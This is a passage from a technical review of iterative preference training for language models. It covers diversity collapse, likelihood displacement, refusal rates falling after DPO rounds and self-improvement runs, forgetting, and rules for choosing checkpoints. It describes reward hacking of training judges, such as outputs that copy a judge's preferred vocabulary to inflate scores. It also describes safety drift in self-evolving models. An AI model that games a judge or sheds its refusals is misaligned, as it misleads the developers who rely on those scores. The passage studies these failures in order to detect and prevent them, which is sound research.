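One remedy for lost diversity is to choose training pairs for variety. The method pools the solutions from all rounds so far, removes outliers, and repeatedly adds the solution that makes the selection most diverse. With 50 samples per problem on GSM8K, this raised the average distance in meaning between correct solutions from 0.106 to 0.152 without lowering first-try accuracy. Selecting from the latest round alone reached 0.145, so pooling added little. But pass@50 fell from 97.5 to 97.2 on GSM8K and from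 60.6 to 58.6 on MATH, so the model had presumably learned more ways to solve the same problems.

More recently, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the effect of individual training stages in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They sampled 16 answers per prompt from the Olmo 3 7B checkpoints on 15 tasks. The table shows how much diversity of meaning each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's.

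| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

DPO reduced the Think model's diversity only slightly, probably because little was left after SFT. Some loss of diversity is welcome, since wrong answers also add variety. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on IFEval but only 38% on MBPP.

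Metrics based on word counts can miss a loss of diversity. On story prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language-model judge still preferred its stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a judge used during training would have favored them.

Part of the cause is that, in the DPO solution, two equally good answers keep the relative odds they had under the reference. DPO therefore can't restore variety that the reference has already lost, as *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. Using Mt as the reference carries each round's loss into the next, on top of the entropy collapse discussed in the section on reference models. Keeping some of M0 in the reference should slow this. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that a KL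 penalty helped preserve entropy in long reinforcement learning runs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes experiments with different penalties in DPO, where the usual KL divergence gave the best accuracy but the least diversity, and swapping its two arguments gave the most diversity but lower accuracy.

An early sign of narrowing is that pass@1 rises while pass@k stays flat and samples become more similar in meaning. These figures are comparable across rounds only if the prompts, sampling temperature and k stay the same. Narrowing matters even to a developer who wants one good answer per prompt, because the next round's judge can choose only among the answers the model still writes.

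### When the chosen answer loses probability

When DPO makes both answers in a pair less likely, the lost probability has to go to other answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answers' average log-probability. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

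Suppose a model must answer with one word, and each word has a position on a scale of agreement, with Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. A word's score is a fixed number plus h times its position, where h is the model's internal state for the prompt. In the training pair, No is the preferred answer and Never is the rejected one. The gradient moves h in the direction of No's position minus Never's, −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards agreement.

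| h | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 65.3% | 4.5% | 30.2% | 0.644 |
| 2 | 22.5% | 0.6% | 76.9% | 0.598 |

The loss keeps falling, and "No" goes from about 5 times as likely as "Never" to 39 times as likely. But the model now usually answers "Yes", which wasn't in the preference pair.

The same thing happens in real models. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo 1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", and repeated this with ten different prompts. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

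Some drops in an answer's probability are legitimate corrections. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, a small online DPO step lowers an answer's probability when the answer wins less often than the model's implied rewards predict. For example, an answer that wins 70% of its comparisons should lose probability if the implied rewards predict 80%.

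### Refusals lost in one round

Razin and colleagues also ran a realistic preference round on two models that already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. A judge model ranked refusals above compliant answers, and PairRM, the small judge from the SPPO experiments, broke ties. After DPO, refusals on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with similar drops on new prompts.

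No pair had a compliant answer preferred over a refusal. But in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, much like training a model to prefer "No" over "Never".

To find the harmful pairs, they derived a similarity score called CHES. Let H_w be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen answer, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Then

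$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

and a higher score means more similar answers. Training on 512 high-scoring pairs from a general preference dataset made the chosen answers much less likely, while training on 512 low-scoring pairs made them more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the effect.

Adding the SFT loss on the chosen answer prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. Keeping 15% also worked, but refusals dropped again when the filter kept more. Replacing the models' own answers with human-labelled ones from a range of models avoided the problem too. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have the highest scores, so a developer could get much of the benefit by discarding tied pairs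 instead of picking a winner.

This risk probably grows over the rounds because chosen and rejected answers become more alike, as they did in the self-rewarding run by Wang and colleagues. A drop in the chosen answers' log-probability is the early warning, but it doesn't show which answers became more likely instead, so a developer who sees a drop should sample new answers to the same prompts and read them.

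Preventing displacement isn't always worthwhile. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found that keeping the chosen answers probable narrows the gap between chosen and rejected answers, though their method still beat DPO on MT-Bench. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tests another loss, SquaredPO, on about 93,000 pairs of summaries. SquaredPO limited the fall in probability, but the model did slightly better than with DPO on coding, worse on science and mathematics, and about the same elsewhere.

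### Skills outside the training prompts

Several loops have run for two to four rounds without measurable harm to other skills. Wang and colleagues evaluated their self-rewarding models on four tests they had not specifically targeted in training.

| Llama 3.1-8B | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 53.1 | 53.0 | 50.5 | 22.0 |
| Ordinary self-rewarding, M1 | 53.8 | 53.2 | 51.6 | 23.2 |
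| Ordinary self-rewarding, M4 | 53.8 | 55.0 | 51.8 | 23.8 |
| Temporal self-rewarding, M1 | 54.5 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 24.4 |
| Temporal self-rewarding, M2 | 54.9 | 56.3 | 54.4 | 26.2 |

Many of these gains are within sampling error, but no score fell below M0's. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their four-round Magnetic Preference Optimization run on Llama 3 8B. The score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, rose from 48.5 to 51.4, and the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, was almost unchanged at 32.6 and 32.9. Only the score on MuSR, which asks questions about long stories, got worse, falling from 42.3 to 40.9. Other loops lost more. For example, the length-penalised run on OpenChat fell seven points on GSM8K.

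A model can forget how to solve some problems even as its average accuracy rises. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds to imitate its own correct solutions, without preference pairs. Accuracy on 1,163 mathematics problems rose by 5.6 points, but the model stopped reliably solving 106 problems that it had previously solved at least half the time. An untrained copy given the same tests typically appeared to lose eight. The researchers had picked problems that the model solved about half the time, where losses are easiest to see, so the rate of loss on ordinary problems would be lower.

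Researchers sampled 128 answers per problem at each checkpoint. With only one answer per problem, an unchanged model tested twice on 200 problems seemed to forget how to solve nine and learn how to solve six. A developer who wants to track individual problems should therefore first test the starting model, M0, several times to learn how many changes occur by chance.

The most direct way to protect a skill is to include prompts for it in training, as Lanchantin and colleagues did when they trained on mathematics and chat together. Averaging checkpoints is less well tested for this purpose. It improved win rates in Fu and Xue's experiment, but win rates don't measure forgotten skills.

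An anchor to the starting model can fail under strong optimization. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on programming problems with reinforcement learning. In one 7B run, accuracy rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps and fell to nearly zero by step 200. Neither a KL penalty nor a penalty on changing important weights prevented this kind of collapse. Most DPO rounds take much gentler steps and may not collapse this way, but the result is a reason not to rely on the anchor alone.

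### Safety behaviour over a run

Refusals can also erode when the training has nothing to do with safety. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters with two reinforcement learning methods that use self-generated tasks. Over 500 steps, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, mostly in the first 200 steps.

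Correct training data doesn't prevent drift. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a 7B coding model that trained on problems it set itself. Its safe-response rate was 63.5% after reinforcement learning and 52.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on only the correct solutions from the same run. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar drift in agents that keep adapting after release.

None of these experiments used iterative DPO, so the size of the drop may not carry over to it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a review from October 2026, lists safety degradation as an established failure of self-improving systems but leaves open how common and persistent it is. Including safety prompts in the loop can make safety improve instead, as it did in Wang and colleagues' Gemma 2B run, where every prompt came from a safety dataset.

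Liu, Fu and Ho propose a narrower anchor. They identify the internal features that most strongly promote refusals in the starting model, less than 2% of the total, and penalise changes to them during training while leaving the rest free to change. This preserved refusals better than adding a safety reward model did, with little loss of capability. The method could be added to iterative DPO, but it needs a tool that breaks the model's activations into interpretable features, and such tools exist for only some models.

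Small safety tests can raise false alarms. Xu and colleagues measured a ten-point fall in refusals with ten prompts, but it disappeared when they used 50. Three repeats of the later test gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, so they could only conclude that any real change was smaller than about 11 points. With 400 unsafe prompts and a refusal rate of 90%, the standard error is 1.5 points, small enough to reveal a decline well before it reaches 25 points. The test should run partway through the first round as well as at the end, and it should include harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on unsafe prompts alone.

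## Deciding when to stop and which checkpoint to keep

Each round usually adds less than the one before, while the risks of drift and reward hacking remain, so the last checkpoint isn't always the one to keep. Most papers fix the number of rounds in advance, usually between two and five. Some then report whichever round scored best on the test.

### Why published runs stopped where they did

| Work | Rounds of preference training | Stated reason |
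|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (SPIN) | 4 | Gains had shrunk almost to zero |
| Pang and colleagues | 4 on GSM8K, 3 on ARC and MATH | Gains shrank, perhaps because the prompts never changed |
| Yuan and colleagues | 2 | None; they list the small number as a limitation |
| Wang and colleagues (temporal self-rewarding) | 2 | Matches the DPO runs in four rounds of the baseline |
| Wolf and colleagues | 4 | None; gains were small after the third |

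These are mostly explanations after the fact. None amounts to a rule, set before the first round, that could have ended the run early.

Two of the groups did use such a rule inside each round. For GSM8K, Pang and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 steps and picked the best checkpoint on 1,000 held-out training problems. They then added those problems back and retrained for the selected number of steps. This keeps the test set out of the choice and trains on all the data, but it assumes the same number of steps suits the larger set. Yuan and colleagues had Claude 2 compare each saved checkpoint's answers with those of the previous one on 253 validation prompts. Their main evaluation used different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4. Both methods would also work between rounds.

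### Why the best round looks better than it is

A checkpoint's score depends partly on its quality and partly on luck with the prompts and the judge's verdicts. The highest-scoring checkpoint in a series tends to be both good and lucky.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score tends to overstate its true win rate. If each AlpacaEval verdict is a win or a loss, a 20% win rate on 805 prompts has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/805), or about 1.4 points. If four rounds produce equally good models, the highest of their four scores will be about 1.5 points above the true win rate on average, and the highest of five about 1.6. The bias is smaller when the checkpoints' errors are correlated, as they are here because every checkpoint answers the same prompts. With a correlation of 0.5, the four-round figure falls to 1.0. When one round is far better than the rest, luck hardly affects the choice,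 so this bias is not a concern for the 26-point gain of Pang and colleagues on GSM8K.

Picking a different round for each benchmark adds the bias to every score. In their text, Wang and colleagues compare their method with ordinary self-rewarding, using its third-round score of 9.4 on Arena-Hard and its fourth-round win rate of 19.7% on AlpacaEval. No single baseline checkpoint achieved both. The bias favours the baseline here, because it had four rounds to pick from and the new method had two, so it can't explain the new method's lead. A paper that compared its own best round with a baseline's last round would gain a point or more from luck alone.

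Choosing a checkpoint by its score on one benchmark inflates that score most. AIPO picked its best round by Arena-Hard score, which inflates its Arena-Hard result but should affect its AlpacaEval results much less.

### Possible stopping rules

**A plateau on a held-out judge** is the most direct sign that training has stopped helping, whatever the cause. However, the held-out score can hide a decline in one skill if another improves, and noise can make a temporary pause in improvement look permanent. The training judge's score is not a substitute because, as Wahi points out, quality may start to fall before that score levels off. He describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

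**A widening gap between the training judge and the held-out judge** is a sign of reward hacking. Scores on different scales can't be meaningfully subtracted, so it is better to have both judges compare the same pairs of answers. If the training judge prefers the new checkpoint on 65% of prompts and the held-out judge prefers it on 51%, the held-out judge confirms little of the apparent gain. This comparison can't detect errors that both judges share, such as a bias toward long answers.

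**A limit on the total KL divergence from M0** needs no judge, but the right limit is hard to know. Wahi gives a bound on how much the judge's average overrating can grow during training:

$$|\text{change in overrating}| \le M\sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}}{2}}$$

M is the width of the range that contains the judge's errors. If scores and true quality both run from 0 to 1, M can be as large as 2. With M = 2, the overrating can change by at most 0.2 at a KL divergence of 0.02. Picking the best of eight answers gives a divergence of roughly 1.2, where the bound is 1.5 and the largest possible change is 2. Training often produces much larger divergences, for which the bound is too loose to be useful.

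Distance also doesn't show whether a policy has moved towards or away from answers the judge overrates. In one of Wahi's examples, the judge overrates one of three possible answers. It overrates a policy that moves away from that answer, to a KL divergence of 0.28, less than one that moves towards it, to a divergence of only 0.013. A sensible limit on distance therefore has to come from earlier runs with the same judge, and it may need to change when the judge does. In Wolf and colleagues' work, retraining the reward model made larger distances safer.

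**Too few usable pairs** is the warning sign that takes the least compute to detect, because a developer can see it before training. On ARC, Pang and colleagues' supply of pairs shrank by three quarters over three rounds, while the gain per round fell from 7.0 points to 1.4 and then 0.5. On GSM8K the supply held steady, yet the last gain was also only half a point. Their method reuses answers when it runs out, so a problem with a single wrong solution can still yield ten pairs. The number of different prompts with at least one pair is therefore a better measure than the number of pairs.

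A small score gap within pairs is weaker evidence for stopping. In Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding run, the gap shrank by a factor of nine while the length-controlled win rate rose every round. A shrinking gap is a good reason to check whether the pairs are ordered correctly before deciding to stop.

**A win rate near 50% against the previous checkpoint** shows that the last round changed little that affects the judge's verdicts. If that is the signal to stop, Yuan and colleagues stopped too soon. The model from their first round of preference training beat its predecessor on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%, and the model from the second round beat its own predecessor on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. Counting ties as half, those are win rates of 72% and 68%. But the answers also grew much longer in the second round, which would raise the win rate if the judge favors longer answers.

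The rule can also miss slow progress. With about 250 prompts, the standard error is around three points, so a true win rate of 53% is hard to distinguish from no change. If the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, four such steps would add up to a 62% win rate over the checkpoint four steps back. Comparing with an older checkpoint as well catches this progress and exposes cycling.

**A minimum score for each skill you want to protect** catches losses that don't show up in chat scores. In Yuan and colleagues' main table, scores on four of the five standard tests fell in both rounds of preference training, although they report that their models did not lose ability on such tests. ARC-Challenge went from 57.5 to 54.5 and then 53.1, and Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, went from 35.5 to 33.1 and then 31.9. HellaSwag and GSM8K fell by two or three points overall, and only MMLU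 held steady.

The floor for a test score should be far enough below M0's score to allow for noise. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions, so two scores can differ by two points through sampling error alone, and the floor should be about four points below M0's score. A larger test allows a tighter floor, but score floors can't protect skills that aren't tested.

### Two reruns, round by round

Wang, Sun and colleagues, who introduced T-SPIN, ran ordinary SPIN on Zephyr-7B for five rounds as a baseline. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions. The last row is calculated from the team's ten test scores.

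| | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| IFEval | 2.76 | 8.12 | 7.95 | 14.46 | 22.25 | 22.88 |
| GSM8K | 25.85 | 30.06 | 32.47 | 36.62 | 33.32 | 35.54 |
| MMLU | 56.90 | 56.25 | 56.86 | 57.74 | 55.88 | 53.59 |
| GPQA | 28.91 | 29.53 | 29.06 | 28.39 | 27.61 | 26.21 |
| Average without IFEval | 42.5 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 42.6 |

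A developer who stopped when the average first fell would have kept M1 and missed M3, which scored a point higher. The fall was only 0.23 points. Based on the test sizes, the average has a standard error of roughly 0.4, so there was no real evidence of a decline.

After the third round, IFEval rose another eight points while MMLU fell four, a tradeoff that can't be seen in the average. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a drop of that size is far larger than sampling error. Without IFEval, the final average is almost exactly where it started. M5 follows instructions best but has the lowest MMLU and GPQA scores of all six models. A rule that MMLU may fall no more than two points below M0's score would exclude M5 but allow M4, and a developer who cares mostly about instruction following might reasonably choose M4 over M3.

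The self-rewarding run on Llama 3.1-8B raises a different problem, because the benchmarks disagree about which round is best.

| | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 8.73 | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 5.96 | 10.99 | 15.71 | 17.08 | 19.69 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| MT-Bench | 4.81 | 5.33 | 5.60 | 5.74 | 5.66 |

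M4 scores higher on AlpacaEval, and M3 scores higher on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. M4's length-controlled lead on AlpacaEval is 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.0 if the errors in the two scores are independent. On Arena-Hard, the gap is 0.6 points, and each score has a 95% margin of about 1.3. The MT-Bench gap is 0.08 on 80 questions. None of these differences is enough to choose between M3 and M4, although both score higher than M0 on all three benchmarks. A direct comparison of M3 and M4 on 1,000 new prompts would have a standard error of at most 1.6 points and would be more useful than a fourth benchmark.

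These estimates account only for variation from sampling prompts. Training again with a different random seed would produce different checkpoints. Most experiments in this literature ran each method once, though Wolf and colleagues are an exception.

### Simple rules on five runs

The next table applies three rules to five published runs. The two Zephyr runs are scored by the ten-test average and the three Llama runs by the length-controlled win rate. Rejection sampling, another baseline from Wang and colleagues, fine-tunes the model on its own highest-rated answers. It started from the same M0 as the self-rewarding run and scored 9.04, 9.58, 8.82 and 6.63 over four rounds.

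| Run | Stop at the first fall | Stop after two falls in a row, keep the best | Earliest checkpoint within one standard error of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, Zephyr | M1 | M3 | M3 |
| T-SPIN without the M0 term, Zephyr | M1 | M5 | M3 |
| SPIN, Llama | M0 | M4 | M0 |
| Rejection sampling, Llama | M2 | M2 | M0 |
| Self-rewarding, Llama | M4 | M4 | M4 |

Stopping at the first drop in the average score can end training too early. In the T-SPIN variant, the average dipped slightly in the second round and then rose by two points.

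Waiting for the score to fall twice in a row avoids that mistake, but this rule triggers in only two of these runs, both times in the last planned round. In runs this short, it amounts to finishing every round and keeping the highest-scoring checkpoint, with the same selection bias. For SPIN on Llama, which ended only 0.2 points above M0, the rule keeps M4.

The rule in the last column is an old statistical convention for choosing the simpler of two models that perform about equally well. It selects M0 for both Llama runs that made no clear progress, and it would lower the score only slightly where progress was real. On GSM8K, it would keep the third-round model of Pang and colleagues over the fourth, which scored half a point higher. Earlier checkpoints have also usually drifted less from M0. But five runs are too few to show that the rule is better, especially since their scores were known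 before it was applied.

### Direct tests of stopping rules

Few studies test stopping rules directly. The most detailed, *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), uses only simulated training runs. Its rule, designed for a shared computing cluster, ends a job after two consecutive falls in its evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. In 60% of the simulated RLHF jobs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the rest it kept rising. One competing rule ended every RLHF job at 65% of its planned length, and another ended a job when its training loss levelled off.

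| Rule | Stops that were correct | Declining runs caught | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point (65%) | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Loss plateau | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The loss rule did badly because the simulation made the loss level off in both healthy and declining runs. The two-fall rule got worse as evaluations became noisier. When the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.03 to 0.12, correct stops fell from 96.6% to 81.1% and the share of declining runs caught fell from 97.6% to 69.6%.

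The simulated declines were large, between 0.10 and 0.30, which made them easy for the rule to detect. Zephyr trained with SPIN lost only half a point out of 100 between the third and fifth rounds. Zhang and colleagues say the main test still missing is to replay the rule on real training records.

Their results on timing are more useful for a preference loop. When the model was evaluated after every 5% of the run, the rule saved 24% of the planned computation. When it was evaluated after every 30%, the rule saved less than 1%, because two falls took most of the run to appear. A four-round loop that evaluates once per round checks only after every 25% of the run, so a developer who wants to save computation should also evaluate within rounds. More checks bring more false alarms. If a model has stopped changing, three successive scores will be in descending order by chance one time in six,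 but stopping then loses nothing.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tests early stopping on Llama 2 7B, trained with ordinary RLHF. Stopping when a statistical detector signalled reward hacking gave a much higher win rate, judged by GPT-4, than training without early stopping. It also beat training with a KL penalty, which, according to the paper, restricted the policy too much. This is encouraging for stopping rules based on detecting hacking directly, but the run used only one reward model and was not divided into rounds.

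Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a stronger result for small decision problems such as grid worlds, where optimising an imperfect reward eventually lowered the true one in 19.3% of their experiments. Their rule stops early enough to prevent any such decline, provided the developer knows how far apart the two rewards can be. Stopping this early gives up 10 to 44% of the reward on average, and nobody knows how to measure the gap between a language model's judge and the true reward.

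The training log may help to choose a checkpoint. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations for agents that handle customer requests. One overfitted until its score on banking tasks fell to 0.01, and another forgot how to do airline and retail tasks. The best guide to performance was whether the chosen answers had become more likely than under the reference model, which was more informative than the margin between chosen and rejected answers. The researchers scored every configuration on the full benchmark, so this guide still needs to be tested on tasks that weren't used to find it.

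The Zephyr rerun of SPIN gives another reason to distrust the margin. On nearly half of the training examples that Wang, Sun and colleagues checked, the model was less likely to write the answer with the higher implied reward than the other answer.

None of these four studies compares stopping rules over several rounds of DPO on a real language model, so the protocol below is based on the statistics of noisy scores and a few published runs.

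### A protocol

Before the first round, the developer should write down the maximum number of rounds, the stopping rule, the single score that will decide which checkpoint to keep, and the minimum acceptable score for each protected skill. The developer should also split the prompts into separate sets for training, monitoring and the final test, and remove near-duplicates. Testing M0 several times on the monitoring set shows how much scores vary by chance.

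The final test should also use human raters or a judge that was not used in training or monitoring. Wahi notes that new prompts and new judges each catch faults the other misses. New prompts can show that a system has memorised cases, and a new judge can reveal a weakness in the old one that affects every prompt.

For runs of three to five rounds, a reasonable rule is to stop after two consecutive rounds that fail to beat the best score so far by at least one standard error, then keep the earliest checkpoint within one standard error of the best. This rule would have ended both fruitless Llama runs, SPIN and rejection sampling, after two rounds and kept M0. On Zephyr, it would have allowed all five rounds of SPIN and kept M3. If a protected skill drops below its floor and a repeat test confirms the drop, the developer should stop the run at once and rule out that checkpoint.

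Fu and Xue argue that a damaged reference model can carry its errors forward. After a failed round, the next one should therefore start from the best checkpoint so far, with something changed.

The log for each round should contain:

- the number of prompts that produced a pair, the number of ties, and the average score gap
- the average log-probability of the chosen answers under the new model and under the reference
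- the KL divergence from M0 and from the last reference
- answer lengths for chosen, rejected and newly generated answers
- win rates from both judges against M0 and the previous checkpoint, with standard errors
- the score on each protected skill
- the random seed and any setting that changed

Keeping every round's weights makes it possible to go back, and to compare two checkpoints directly when their scores are close.

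After choosing a checkpoint, the developer runs the final test once, comparing that checkpoint with M0. If the result is disappointing and the developer tries another checkpoint on the same prompts, those prompts have become a second monitoring set, and the final test needs new prompts. This happens even if nobody reads the answers, because an overall score is enough to influence the choice. A team that checks AlpacaEval after every round has used it for monitoring and should report it that way.

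A reviewer should ask for one table with the scores of every round, including M0, and for the prompts and judge used to decide which round to keep. The baseline should have been selected by the same rule from the same number of candidates. The reviewer could also ask how many training runs each score is based on, and request a sample of answers from the chosen checkpoint and the one before it.

A reviewer with the raw outputs can recompute scores when published figures conflict. For example, Wang and colleagues report the first-round length-controlled win rate of their full method as 20.48 in one table and 24.08 in another. They also write that the method's MT-Bench score peaked in the first round, but their tables show a higher score in the second.
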